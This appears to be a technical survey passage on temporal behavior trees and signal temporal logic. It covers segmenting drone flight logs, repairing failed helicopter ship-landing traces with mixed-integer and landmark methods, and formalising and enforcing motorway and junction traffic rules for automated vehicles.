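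Schirmer and colleagues analysed 325 flights, 25 by each of thirteen people. The summary of the thesis chapter and the conclusion of the 2024 paper both mention 25 human operators, evidently by mistake, since the main text of each work gives thirteen people with 25 flights each.

The specification is a sequence of seven leaves. The first six each require the pilot to reach a waypoint and avoid the obstacles, and the last requires the pilot to reach the end point. The scores showed the following pattern:

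- In phase 1, most people succeeded, and their scores varied little.
- In phase 2, very few people succeeded, and only on a few attempts.
- In phases 3 to 6, people succeeded on average, but their scores varied from one attempt to the next.
- In phase 7, people consistently failed.

A single score for the whole flight would have hidden most of this, because the failure in phase 7 would have made the score negative no matter how well someone flew the middle of the course.

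The evidence for the pattern is thin, however. Schirmer and colleagues, who call their analysis preliminary, show the scores of four people and say the trends were consistent across all participants, but they don't give success rates. They suspect that phase 2 was difficult because an obstacle stands right beside the waypoint. The leaf combines reaching the waypoint with avoiding obstacles, so its score alone can't be used to determine whether people missed the waypoint or hit the building. A parallel node with a separate leaf for each condition would distinguish the two failures.

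When every pilot fails the same phase, the specification may be at fault. Pilots finished the simulator task by flying into a large target sphere above the landing pad at less than 7 metres per second, which started an automatic landing. If the end point in the specification was smaller than this sphere or in a slightly different place, pilots could complete the task and still fail phase 7. Byeon and colleagues also recorded flights by two experts who could reliably pass every waypoint and reach the target. Scoring those flights with the same tree would have been a simple way to test the specification, but Schirmer and colleagues don't report doing so.

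The pilots' impressions don't match the scores either. Some participants told Byeon and colleagues that the curved section from the third waypoint to the last was harder than the straight sections before and after it. According to the segmentation, people did worst in phases 2 and 7, both in the straight sections. Both findings can be right, since a pilot may find a section hard and still fly it accurately, but the difference is another reason to check the thresholds.

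The original experiment had 40 novices in three groups. A computer helped two of the groups during flights 11 to 20, either by blocking bad commands or by adding its own. Schirmer and colleagues don't explain how they selected their thirteen people or which groups they came from, so better scores in those flights could reflect the computer's help instead of the pilot's learning. Byeon and colleagues had also excluded anyone who passed more than half the waypoints on the first attempt, so the results apply only to people who began with little skill.

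### Comparison with experts and other methods

Neither study compared the phase boundaries with boundaries marked by an expert. For the eight ship landings, a pilot would have to mark only three boundaries per log, or 24 in all. The comparison should allow for cuts that score equally well. It would also be useful to repeat the study with logs from real flights, where sensor noise would make propositions switch between true and false near their limits. That would shorten the stride and could make the calculation too slow again.

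Lin, Byeon and Hwang divide drone flights into parts differently in *Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control* (January 2026). Their work comes from Purdue University, where the pilot experiment took place. They train a statistical model on expert flights to find recurring patterns of movement and control, which they treat as separate skills. The engineer chooses the number of skills but doesn't write a formula for any of them.

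This avoids errors in a handwritten specification, but the segments may not match the steps of a task. A pattern such as turning could occur several times in one flight, whereas each leaf in the waypoint tree represents one stage. The learned model also measures how closely a novice resembles an expert, so a safe but unusual flight could score badly. Lin and colleagues tested their system with simulated pilots, so their results don't show which method would better describe the 325 human flights.

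The segmentation tool is public and listed in Helmholtz's research-software directory as *tbt segmentation*, so other groups can test it on their own logs. Temporal behavior trees are also used in robot learning. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) uses them to correct faulty demonstrations before a robot learns from them. Its tests involved navigation tasks, not flight logs, and Schirmer is one of its two lead authors, so it isn't an independent check on the segmentation results.

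## Repairing the part of a trajectory that failed

Segmentation can show that a landing failed during the hold, and by what margin. An engineer may also want to know what the helicopter should have done instead, and whether it could have done so in the time available. *Trace repair* computes a corrected trajectory that meets the specification and stays as close as possible to the recorded one.

Schirmer and colleagues developed the method for temporal behavior trees in 2025. Schirmer traces the idea to earlier research on algorithms that correct a word by changing as few letters as possible to make it fit a pattern. A flight log needs a different approach because the laws of motion link its entries. Moving the helicopter two metres in one entry also changes the speeds it needs before and after.

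### The repair problem

The method starts with a recorded trace σ, a tree *T* that the trace fails, and a model *M* of how the vehicle moves. The repaired trace σ_R is the solution of

minimise *J*(σ, σ_R), where σ_R obeys *M*, σ_R ⊨ *T*, and |σ_R| = |σ|

Here *J* measures the change, and |σ| is the number of states in σ. The last condition means every repaired state replaces exactly one recorded state, so a repair can't change the trajectory's duration.

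The vehicle model must be linear. If *X* is the state at one step and *U* the control command, the next state is *AX* + *BU*, where *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. For movement along one axis, with position *p*, speed *v*, commanded acceleration *u* and time step *t*, this gives

next *p* = *p* + *vt* + ½*ut*²
next *v* = *v* + *ut*

Upper and lower limits on *u* keep the repair from demanding impossible accelerations.

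The function behind each atomic proposition must be linear too. Distance to a point is not linear, so "within two metres of the hold point" has to be approximated, for example by a box. A cube that fits inside the two-metre sphere extends only about 1.15 metres from the centre along each axis, which makes the requirement stricter. A cube that encloses the sphere has corners almost 3.5 metres from the centre and accepts some positions that should fail.

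### Measuring the change

Schirmer and colleagues consider three ways to score a repair. The *L1 distance* adds up the absolute differences between the recorded and repaired values over all states. The *Hamming distance* counts the states that changed. The third uses the robustness of the repaired trace and favours satisfying the specification by a large margin over staying close to the recording.

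The failed version of the six-sample hold shows how these differ. The helicopter was 5, 3, 1.5, 1, 2.1 and 2.4 metres from the hold point, and the requirement was three consecutive samples within two metres. If the helicopter moves along a straight line and the vehicle model is ignored for the moment, there are four possible repairs:

| Samples used for the hold | Corrections | Total distance | States changed |
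|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 m and 1 m | 4 m | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.1 m and 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 2 |

Minimizing the L1 distance selects samples 3 to 5 for repair. The Hamming distance is the same for that repair and for one that moves the same samples ten times as far, because it counts only how many samples change. Maximizing robustness alone would move three samples all the way to the hold point, giving a robustness score of 2 metres.

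With the vehicle model included, even the 0.1-metre correction affects several states. If the samples are one second apart, moving the fifth position 0.1 metres closer means changing the preceding acceleration by −0.2 metres per second squared, which also changes the speed by 0.2 metres per second. To rejoin the recorded path at a seventh sample, the next two accelerations would have to change by +0.4 and −0.2, which would also move the sixth position by 0.1 metres.

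Like the robustness score, the L1 distance depends on the units. If the log records headings in radians and positions in metres, turning the helicopter by ten degrees adds about 0.17 to the distance, while moving it by 20 centimetres adds 0.2. The solver would therefore choose the turn if either change alone could repair the trajectory.

A repair with the smallest L1 distance also tends to move the trajectory only as far as the limit. In the table, the corrected fifth sample is exactly two metres from the hold point, so the repaired trace scores zero. A helicopter that followed it with a centimetre of error could fail again.

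Schirmer and colleagues therefore allow a weighted sum of the three costs. The solver minimises this sum, so the robustness term must have a minus sign, although the published formula has a plus.

They compared two objective functions on a simulated robot that had to reach one of three places and find an apple or an orange there, while staying out of restricted areas. The robot narrowly missed both the place and the fruit, and it entered a restricted area. Subsampling cut its trace from 540 entries to 68. Repair took 6 seconds with the L1 distance alone, and 21 seconds with a weight of 0.01 on the L1 distance and 0.99 on robustness. Both repaired paths completed the task and still resembled the original, but the second stayed further from the restricted area. The second would make a safer plan, while the first better shows how small the original errors were.

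### Writing the problem for a solver

A specification can leave choices open. For example, the helicopter may reach the hold point at any of hundreds of moments and may use any of four manoeuvres. Schirmer and colleagues express these choices in a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

For an STL formula, the program has a binary variable *z* for each subformula at each state. The variable is 1 if the subformula holds there and 0 if it doesn't. Linear inequalities connect the variables. For "φ and ψ", they are

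*z* ≤ *z*φ, *z* ≤ *z*ψ, *z* ≥ *z*φ + *z*ψ − 1

so *z* can be 1 only if both parts are 1, and must be 1 if they are. For "φ or ψ", they are

*z* ≥ *z*φ, *z* ≥ *z*ψ, *z* ≤ *z*φ + *z*ψ

The same inequalities, with a term for each state in the interval, cover "always" and "eventually".

A tree needs more variables, one for each entry in the segmentation algorithm's table. For a sequence of two leaves on a trace of ten states, the program contains an "or" over the nine possible cuts, and each option is an "and" of the two leaves, each on its own stretch of the trace.

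An STL formula φ on *N* states needs (|AP| + |φ|) · *N* binary variables, where |AP| is the number of atomic propositions and |φ| is the size of the formula. A tree needs (|AP| + |*T*|) · *N*². For each proposition and each part of the tree, that is about a million variables with 1,014 states and about 643 million with 25,349 states. Solving such a program can also take time exponential in the length of the trace, because the solver may have to explore many combinations of zeros and ones.

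Schirmer and colleagues propose two ways to shrink the problem. Incremental repair uses the cuts from an existing segmentation, so the solver doesn't have to search for them. Landmark repair also sets the remaining choices in advance.

### Incremental repair

The algorithm first tries to correct only the leaves that failed:

1. List all failing leaves. If the stretches of two failing leaves overlap, put them in one group.
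2. Take a group and repair its stretch of the trace. Require the vehicle to be able to get from the repaired stretch to the next recorded state.
3. If this has no solution, try again without that requirement.
4. If either attempt succeeds, check whether the change has affected any other leaf or broken the connection to it. If not, keep the repair. Otherwise, repair the affected leaves together with the group.
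5. If both attempts fail, move up to the nearest node of the tree that contains the whole group, and repair that part of the specification instead.

Step 5 lets the solver move the cuts below that node, which makes the problem larger. In the worst case, the algorithm reaches the root and has to solve the original problem for the whole trace.

The segmentation also determines which manoeuvre the repair follows, because it includes only one branch at each fallback. To consider other manoeuvres, an engineer must repair the alternative segmentations too. Schirmer and colleagues state that if repair fails for the segmentations covering every fallback choice, no trace of the same length can satisfy the tree under the vehicle model. They prove that the algorithm terminates, but not that its repair is the smallest possible. A different cut might allow a smaller change, but the algorithm tries one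 only after the local repair attempts have failed.

### The ship landing, step by step

The main test used a failed landing that lasted 126 seconds. Subsampling reduced its 25,349 entries to 1,014 states, or about eight a second. The best segmentation followed the 45-degree manoeuvre:

| Phase | States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the hold point | 266 | failed |
| Hold | 41 | failed |
| Move to the touchdown point | 275 | failed |
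| Descend | 432 | passed |

Schirmer and colleagues simplified the helicopter's motion to four independent chains of the kind shown above, one for each direction in space and one for heading. They changed only the helicopter's states and left the ship's alone. With the L1 distance as the cost, the algorithm took seven steps:

| Step | Phases repaired | End must fit the next recorded state | Time (s) | Outcome |
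|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move to touchdown point | yes | 3.72 | no solution |
| 2 | move to touchdown point | no | 3.86 | solved, but affects the descent |
| 3 | move to touchdown point, descent | yes | 10.93 | solved |
| 4 | hold | yes | 0.60 | no solution |
| 5 | hold | no | 0.85 | solved, but affects the move to the hold point |
| 6 | move to hold point, hold | yes | 4.55 | no solution |
| 7 | move to hold point, hold | no | 5.11 | solved |

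The total was 29.62 seconds, including 8.87 seconds for the three attempts that found no solution. Segmentation took up to another 30 seconds. The algorithm never had to move up the tree.

The repair made only small corrections to the helicopter's position. The largest changes were to its heading, roughly between states 350 and 600, because the third leaf required the helicopter to stay aligned with the ship all the way to the touchdown point. The tree in the segmentation study required alignment only on arrival, so much of the heading correction might have been unnecessary with that formula.

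The seven steps also leave it unclear whether the hold joins correctly to the move to the touchdown point. Step 6 found no repair that fitted the next state, and step 7 succeeded only after the algorithm dropped this requirement. The algorithm should then have checked the join and continued if it was broken. It stopped, so the check presumably passed, perhaps because step 3 had already changed the state on the other side, but the paper doesn't explain this. A simple check would be to run the vehicle model and the monitor over the complete repaired trace.

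For comparison, Schirmer and colleagues tried to solve the whole problem at once, but the full encoding of the tree ran out of memory on a computer with 32 gigabytes. They then wrote the landing as a single STL formula, without the condition on the heading during the move to the touchdown point. The solver took 2,200.40 seconds, about 74 times as long as incremental repair, or about 37 times as long if segmentation adds 30 seconds to the repair.

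The two methods repaired the trace against different requirements, so the comparison isn't exact. The simplification should have favoured the slower method, so the difference in speed is convincing for this landing. But with the single formula, the solver could choose the time of each phase freely, so it might have found a smaller change. The paper doesn't compare how much the two repairs changed the trace.

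In the segmentation study, the only failed landings that best matched the 45-degree manoeuvre were the two attempts at the oblique one. The repaired log is probably from one of these, although its length is slightly above the range given for the eight logs. If so, the large heading correction turned an imperfect oblique landing into a good 45-degree landing. An engineer trying to fix the oblique controller would need a repair based on the oblique segmentation, even if it required a larger change.

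### Landmark repair

Even with fixed cuts, a leaf such as "eventually above the touchdown point" requires the solver to make a choice for every state in its stretch. Landmark repair makes these choices in advance. A *landmark* is a minimal set of conditions on particular states that is enough to satisfy the specification. "Eventually" needs only one condition on one state, while a five-second hold needs conditions on all of its states.

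Suppose a robot must reach *x* ≥ 2.5 at some point in the next eleven states. The recorded trace never gets there, but it comes closest at position 7, with a margin of about −0.5. The algorithm takes this state as its first landmark and requires *x* ≥ 2.5 there. Because the algorithm has now chosen when the robot must meet the requirement, the problem no longer needs binary variables and becomes an ordinary linear program, which computers solve much faster.

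The closest state may not be the best landmark, since a vehicle moving fast in the wrong direction may be easier to redirect a few seconds later. The algorithm therefore tries other landmarks and keeps a new repair only if it has a lower cost than the best one so far. It first tests states far apart, because neighbouring states usually lead to similar repairs, and then reduces the spacing. The user sets the initial spacing and how quickly it shrinks. The vehicle model and the cost function stay the same, so the algorithm only has to change the landmark between attempts. An engineer can stop at any time after the first success and use the best repair found.

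The L1 distance can be used in a linear program. Schirmer and colleagues list the Hamming distance as suitable too, but counting changed states normally needs a binary variable for each state. They acknowledge that the robustness cost also needs binary variables.

The method was tested on a version of the ship landing that was harder for the solver. The original tree required the helicopter to be above the touchdown point in the last state of the third phase. The harder version dropped "in the last state", so the helicopter could be above that point in any of the 275 states. Incremental repair then took 278.32 seconds instead of 29.62. Landmark repair found its first solution after 12 seconds, and after about 40 seconds it had one whose cost was within 2.5 of the incremental result.

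That difference is small compared with the total. The costs in the published plot range from about 5,200 to 6,400, or more than five units for each of the 1,014 states. The total combines positions with other quantities, and the paper doesn't break it down. If the log records headings in degrees, a ten-degree correction over 500 states would alone account for 5,000 units.

With the new formula, the repaired trajectory also reached the touchdown point around state 450 instead of state 581, about 16 seconds earlier, and its heading needed no correction after that. An engineer who used the repair to explain the failure would therefore see a much shorter heading problem, even though the recorded flight was the same.

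Landmark repair also found a solution for the full log of more than 25,000 entries within 362 seconds, so it can handle a realistic log without subsampling. The result doesn't show how close the solution is to the smallest possible change, because the paper doesn't report the size of the change and the exact method can't provide a minimum for comparison.

Another advantage of a full-length repair is that it has no missing entries. A repair of the subsampled trace leaves out 24 of every 25 entries, so someone has to fill them in before flying or simulating the path. Schirmer's proof about subsampled traces doesn't cover the added entries, so the completed trajectory needs another check.

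### How local the correction is

In the ship landing, segmentation kept the position changes small, but the algorithm still had to process every state. The final repairs in steps 3 and 7 cover all four phases, including the descent that had passed. Most of the time saved must therefore have come from splitting the trace in two and fixing the cuts.

A rule that covers the whole flight makes local repair harder. In the robot search, "always avoid the restricted areas" applied to all 68 states and overlapped with every other leaf, so any change to obey it could move the robot away from the fruit. Schirmer and colleagues report that this rule had the largest effect on run time. They suggest copying it into the individual leaves, so that each repair has to obey it only on its own stretch, but they didn't test this. The ship landing had no such rule, and adding a requirement to keep clear of the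 ship's superstructure would make it a more demanding test.

The cuts can also be in the wrong place for a repair. Schirmer calls the segmentation a heuristic that may be wrong, for example because of limits in the vehicle model. For the drone that had to visit A and then B, the best segmentation gave A only the first sample, where the drone missed A by 0.4 metres. If the drone's starting position is fixed, that segment can't be repaired, and the algorithm has to move up to the sequence node and solve the whole problem. With the cut after the third sample, a correction of 0.5 metres at the end would have been enough, provided the drone could make it in time.

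Segmentation also maximises the worst margin, while repair minimises the L1 distance, which adds up all the corrections. Suppose one division of a trace has a 41-state hold that misses by 0.4 metres throughout, and another has a single state that misses by 0.5 metres. Segmentation selects the first because it scores −0.4 against −0.5. But repairing the first takes at least 16.4 metres of correction in total, while repairing the second might take little more than half a metre. Trying several segmentations and keeping the smallest repair would reduce this problem but take more computing time.

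The linear model determines which trajectories count as possible, but it treats sideways and vertical movement as independent. A real helicopter accelerates sideways by tilting its rotor, which also affects its lift, so a repaired path that climbs and accelerates sideways at the same time may be within both of the model's limits and still be impossible to fly. Schirmer and colleagues don't report flying the repaired trajectory in the original simulator, which would have tested this directly.

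Some natural corrections are impossible because the repaired trajectory must be as long as the recorded one. If a helicopter left the hold after three seconds instead of five, the repair can't simply extend the flight by two seconds. That time must be saved elsewhere, perhaps by flying faster to the hold point or to the deck. If the acceleration limits don't allow that, there is no repair, even though a slightly longer flight would have passed. Schirmer lists repairs of a different length as future work, but mainly with shorter traces in mind.

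The algorithms work best when the recorded trace almost satisfies the specification. Schirmer and colleagues note that when a flight failed badly, using the full encoding from the start or computing a new, unrelated trace can be faster. A new trace could show how to fly the manoeuvre correctly, but it would explain little about the recorded failure.

### Explanations, plans and training data

Schirmer and colleagues suggest using repaired traces to explain failures, correct the output of an untrusted planner, and give a learning system better examples.

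The ship landing and the robot search demonstrate the first use. In a plot of the landing, the repaired path runs beside the recorded one and makes a small position error visible. Neither the 2025 paper nor Schirmer's thesis reports a trial with users, so it is not yet known whether this helps engineers find faults. A trial could give engineers failed logs with known causes and compare how often they find the cause with a segmentation alone and with both a segmentation and a repair.

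The experiments don't test the second use, correcting a plan before the vehicle follows it, because both repaired traces came from completed runs. This use also requires a quick answer. Half a minute is acceptable for planning a landing well in advance, but too slow for avoiding an obstacle.

Puranic and colleagues tested the third use in 2026 with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For each task, they collected 50 demonstrations from partly trained or careless programs and repaired the demonstrations that broke the specification. Each repair took under one second on a small grid and under three seconds for simulated robots that moved freely. The learning program received extra reward for staying close to positions on the repaired paths and a penalty for straying too far from them.

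On the grid, this program learned faster and performed better than one that received only an occasional reward, especially on larger maps. In a test with obstacles, a single car-like robot reached its goal in all 100 runs whether it was trained with repaired demonstrations or a reward designed by experts, with similar penalties for touching obstacles. With two robots and two goals, both methods again succeeded every time, but the one with repaired demonstrations had a 47 percent lower penalty rate.

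These results show that repaired traces can be useful for training, but not how much the repair contributed. The researchers don't report a comparison with the unrepaired demonstrations. Their program also received a reward based on the score from a temporal-behavior-tree monitor, which could explain part of the improvement. Training a third version with the monitor's reward and the original demonstrations would separate the two effects.

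The repaired paths also came from particular layouts, but the obstacles and goals moved between runs, so a position that was safe in one layout could be inside an obstacle in another. Puranic and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest making the extra reward depend on what the robot currently observes.

Training can also use a failed trace without repairing it. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) use segmentation to find the subtask that limits a program's performance, then train the program more on that subtask.

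## Checking traffic rules and correcting a planned trajectory

Trace repair corrects the traces of flights that are already over, but an automated car's trajectory can be corrected before the car follows it. The car's planner computes where the car should be over the next few seconds. This planned trajectory is also a trace, so a monitor can check it against the traffic rules, and a second program can correct it.

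### From a road law to a formula

German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can generally stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich turned this and eight other motorway rules into formulas. They drew on legislation, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They restated each rule in precise everyday language that a lawyer could check, then translated it into logic.

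They used metric temporal logic, which has time intervals like STL's but works with propositions that are simply true or false. It also has operators that look backwards. O[0,3 s] φ ("once") is true if φ held at some moment in the last three seconds. In simplified form, the rule is

□((*sameLane* ∧ *inFront* ∧ ¬O[0,3 s] *cutInStarts*) → *safeDistance*)

The monitor evaluates this rule for every vehicle within sensor range. The proposition *cutInStarts* is true in the first state where the other vehicle is crossing the line into the car's lane. Without the three-second allowance, a driver would break the rule whenever someone else pulled in too close. The researchers chose the length of the allowance, which is a parameter.

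For a follower at speed *v* and a leader at speed *w*, the safe distance is

*d* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*) + *vt*

where *b* and *c* are the strongest braking of the follower and the leader, and *t* is the follower's reaction time. The first two terms are the braking distances of the two vehicles, and the third is the distance the follower covers before braking. Take a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s. If both can brake at 8 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds, the distance is 56.25 − 39.06 + 12, or about 29.2 metres. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

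| Assumptions, at the same speeds | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Braking 8 m/s² for both, reaction time 0.4 s | 29.2 m |
| The same, with a reaction time of 1 s | 47.2 m |
| The same as the first row, but both brake at only 5 m/s², as on a wet road | 39.5 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues' values: follower 10 m/s², leader 10.5 m/s², reaction time 0.3 s | 24.2 m |

The formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop, so it is reliable only if the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 18.3 metres, but the gap shrinks by 21.1 metres before the speeds match, so cars that start 18.3 metres apart collide while both are moving. Maierhofer and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the leader brakes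 harder. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover to prove the safe-distance condition correct.

Under the cut-in allowance, a follower can recover a safe distance even while the gap shrinks. Suppose a car at 25 m/s pulls in 15 metres ahead of one at 30 m/s, where the first row of the table requires 29.2 metres. If the follower brakes gently at 2 m/s² for three seconds, the gap shrinks to 9 metres, but the required distance falls to 6.5 metres because the follower is now slightly slower than the leader. The formula sets no limit on the gap during those three seconds, so another rule has to forbid a collision.

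Developers can apply the same formula to decisions from a language model. *SanDRA* (2025) checks these decisions against the safe-distance rule in a separate step, because a rule in the model's prompt could be ambiguous and the model might reason about it incorrectly.

### How often human drivers break the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues monitored more than 2,500 vehicles in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each trajectory lasted several seconds.

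| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Stay within the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop; do not reverse or turn round; form an emergency lane | 100% each |
| All of these | 36.56% |

The ninth rule, about vehicles joining from a ramp, didn't apply because the recordings contain no access ramps. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.27 percent, and 63.44 percent of vehicles broke at least one rule. This means fewer than 2 percent of vehicles broke more than one rule, so few drivers both followed too closely and drove too fast.

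Some of the close following is surely real. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds suits a computer better than a person, and it keeps the required distance short. With the researchers' values, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need only 11.1 metres between them.

But the formula probably overstates the number of offenders. A car that straddles two lanes counts as in both, so a driver who closes in on a truck while pulling out to overtake can break the rule until the car has completely left the lane. If a recording starts one second after a cut-in began, the monitor misses its start and doesn't apply the allowance. A truck at 81 km/h fails the speed rule just as a car far over the limit does. Any car above 180 km/h on an unrestricted stretch also fails, because the researchers set that limit for a vehicle whose sensors reach 200 metres.

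The perfect scores are less informative than they look, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, reversed or got stuck in congestion. They show that these three formulas raise no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but testing whether the formulas detect real violations would require recordings that contain some.

The same problem affects a later result for junctions. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found that about 90 percent of vehicles at two junctions in the inD drone recordings complied with the stop sign rule. Most of the others rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it. But most vehicles never passed the stop sign, and the formula counts as satisfied for them. If a quarter of the vehicles had faced the sign, for example, an overall failure rate of 10 percent would mean a rate of 40 percent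 among those vehicles.

The stop-sign formula is also strict. It requires the car to stand still for three seconds within one metre of the line, so a driver fails by stopping for only two seconds or by stopping a metre and a half short. The compliance rate measures how well drivers meet these thresholds, not how many of them a police officer would fine. Comparing the monitor's verdicts with those of traffic lawyers on the same recordings would test the formulas more directly.

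### The last chance to comply

Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use STL versions of these rules to correct plans. Their program works with any planner, because it needs only the planned trajectory. It looks for two moments:

- The **time to violation** is the first step at which the plan breaks a rule. The calculation follows the minimum and maximum rules of the robustness score, with time steps in place of margins.
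- The **time to comply** is the last step before the violation from which the car can still obey the rule.

The program keeps the plan up to the time to comply and replaces the rest. In one motorway example, the plan covers 20 steps of 0.2 seconds. It breaks the safe-distance rule at step 13 and the speed limit at step 15, but full braking from step 12 can still prevent both violations. The program therefore keeps the first 2.4 seconds and replaces the last 1.6. Lin and colleagues argue that frequently replanning the whole trajectory makes a car's behaviour inconsistent and can confuse other road users.

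Finding the exact time to comply would mean considering infinitely many control inputs. The program instead tests a few simple manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering, and takes the latest step from which one of them works. The complete repair has five steps:

1. A logic solver chooses a way to satisfy the rule. For the safe-distance rule, the car could open the gap or leave the lane. The solver starts with the conditions that seem easiest to change, according to a model trained on recorded traffic.
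2. The program finds the time to comply for that choice.
3. It computes the region of the road that the car could reach at each later step while complying.
4. An optimiser finds a smooth trajectory through those regions.
5. The monitor checks the result, and the program returns it only if it complies.

If one of these steps fails, the solver rules out that choice and tries another. It normally applies each choice to the whole plan, which is stricter than the rule. A car that keeps a safe distance for two seconds and then changes lane obeys the rule throughout, but neither "always keep the distance" nor "always be in another lane" holds for the whole plan. Lin and colleagues loosen the requirement around the violation to recover some of the valid plans that this excludes.

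A short plan also makes some rules easy to satisfy. In the stop-sign example, the program repairs a four-second plan by keeping the car behind the line until the plan ends. The car doesn't have to complete its three-second stop within the plan, so the monitor must reject any later plan that crosses the line before the stop is complete.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenarios from highD and inD in which the recorded vehicle broke a rule. They compared it with two planners that replan the whole trajectory. One solves a mixed-integer program similar to the one for trace repair, and the other generates many candidate trajectories and checks them in order of cost. The times below come from one example of each type.

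| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop sign | Right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5%, 127 ms | 98.9%, 88 ms | 75.0%, 193 ms |
| Replanning, mixed-integer | 97.7%, 1,708 ms | 69.7%, 699 ms | 33.3%, 2,401 ms |
| Replanning, candidates | 98.4%, 1,408 ms | 67.0%, 218 ms | 32.4%, 1,812 ms |

Across all the scenarios, a repair took 114 milliseconds on average, and more than 96 percent took less than 200 milliseconds. On the motorway, the three methods succeeded about equally often, so the advantage of repair there is speed. At junctions, repair also succeeded more often, but part of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The mixed-integer planner can handle only simple shapes, so they enlarged the area where two paths cross into a polygon around it, which often left the planner no room for a solution. The candidate planner's success also depends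 on its settings. In the right-of-way example, it found no solution among 270 candidates and needed 5,508 to find one.

Keeping the early part of the plan doesn't always help. Repairs for right of way took 181 milliseconds when the program kept it, but 117 when the program replaced the whole plan and skipped the slow search for the time to comply. For the other two types of repair, keeping the early part was faster and gave smoother trajectories.

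Some failures were unavoidable because the recorded vehicle was already in a position from which no lawful trajectory existed. Others occurred because the program's approximations were too coarse. When the program finds no repair, Lin and colleagues suggest using a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible, or a fail-safe trajectory that brings the car to safety.

Every trajectory the program returns complies with the formula if other road users move as predicted. In a test with the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers assumed that each road user would keep its current acceleration. They also installed the program in a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop signs. The van stopped in front of the line, but for about five seconds instead of three, because processing the sensor data slowed planning, monitoring and repair. This test shows that the method runs on a real vehicle,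 but it covered only a single rule on a test drive.

### Small corrections in milliseconds

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) takes a faster and rougher approach. The program sits between the planner and the controller of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and scores each plan against STL versions of Chinese traffic laws. It intervenes when the score falls to a chosen threshold, even if the plan is still legal, because the predictions behind the plan may be wrong.

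REDriver finds the first point in the plan where the score is too low. It then calculates which quantity under the car's control would raise the score fastest and changes that quantity. The calculation uses smooth approximations of minimum and maximum so that the score has a usable gradient.

In one of the paper's examples, a traffic light will turn red, and the stop line is 44 metres ahead. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres before the line after six seconds and 0.75 metres past it after eight. REDriver moves the six-second position back by 7.7 metres and leaves the other positions unchanged. This raises the score for the first six seconds from 6.15 to 13.85, but the eight-second position is still past the line. To follow the corrected plan exactly, the car would have to cover 3.3 metres in the two seconds before the six-second position and 16.6 metres in the two seconds after it.

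Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such links between quantities because the planner is a black box to them. Apollo keeps producing new plans, so REDriver gets further chances to correct the approach. The researchers prove that a small enough change in the chosen direction raises the score, which is much weaker than proving that the car will obey the law.

They tested REDriver in a simulator at three junctions where Apollo tended to break the law on traffic lights. Each figure is the number of lawful runs out of 100:

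| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

The program often acts too late with a threshold of 0, while a threshold of 1.0 makes it change plans that needed no correction, including 43 percent of all plans at the single-direction junction. The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, which is far quicker than the repairs by Lin and colleagues.

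At the first two junctions, where the gains were large, Apollo broke the rules by being too cautious, often failing to drive on at a green light. REDriver got the car moving, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. These gains are weaker evidence that REDriver can restrain a car that is about to do something dangerous. The simulator also did not support several laws, such as the duty to use fog lights.

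### Replanning one window, or changing one command

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Perception and Planning*, correct only the parts of a plan that fail a check. Their program moves a short window along the plan. If the window contains a collision or an impossible movement, or its STL score is negative, the program tries random short moves to find a new path across the window. It gives priority to paths that are smooth, score well and stay near the original.

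In tests on a simulated factory vehicle whose neural-network planner works directly from camera images, window repair raised the share of successful runs from 71 to 88 percent in familiar layouts. In three sets of unfamiliar layouts, success rates rose only from 7–14 percent to 11–23 percent. If the network is wrong about where the vehicle should go, a better path across one window won't help. The method doesn't guarantee a repair, because its random search can miss a path that would work. A window's score can also be misleading, because a vehicle that must reach a zone within 28 steps hasn't failed if it is still outside after ten.

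Baird and Coogan, in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, offer a much stronger guarantee. Their program changes an ordinary controller's next command as little as possible while ensuring that some sequence of later commands can still satisfy the specification.

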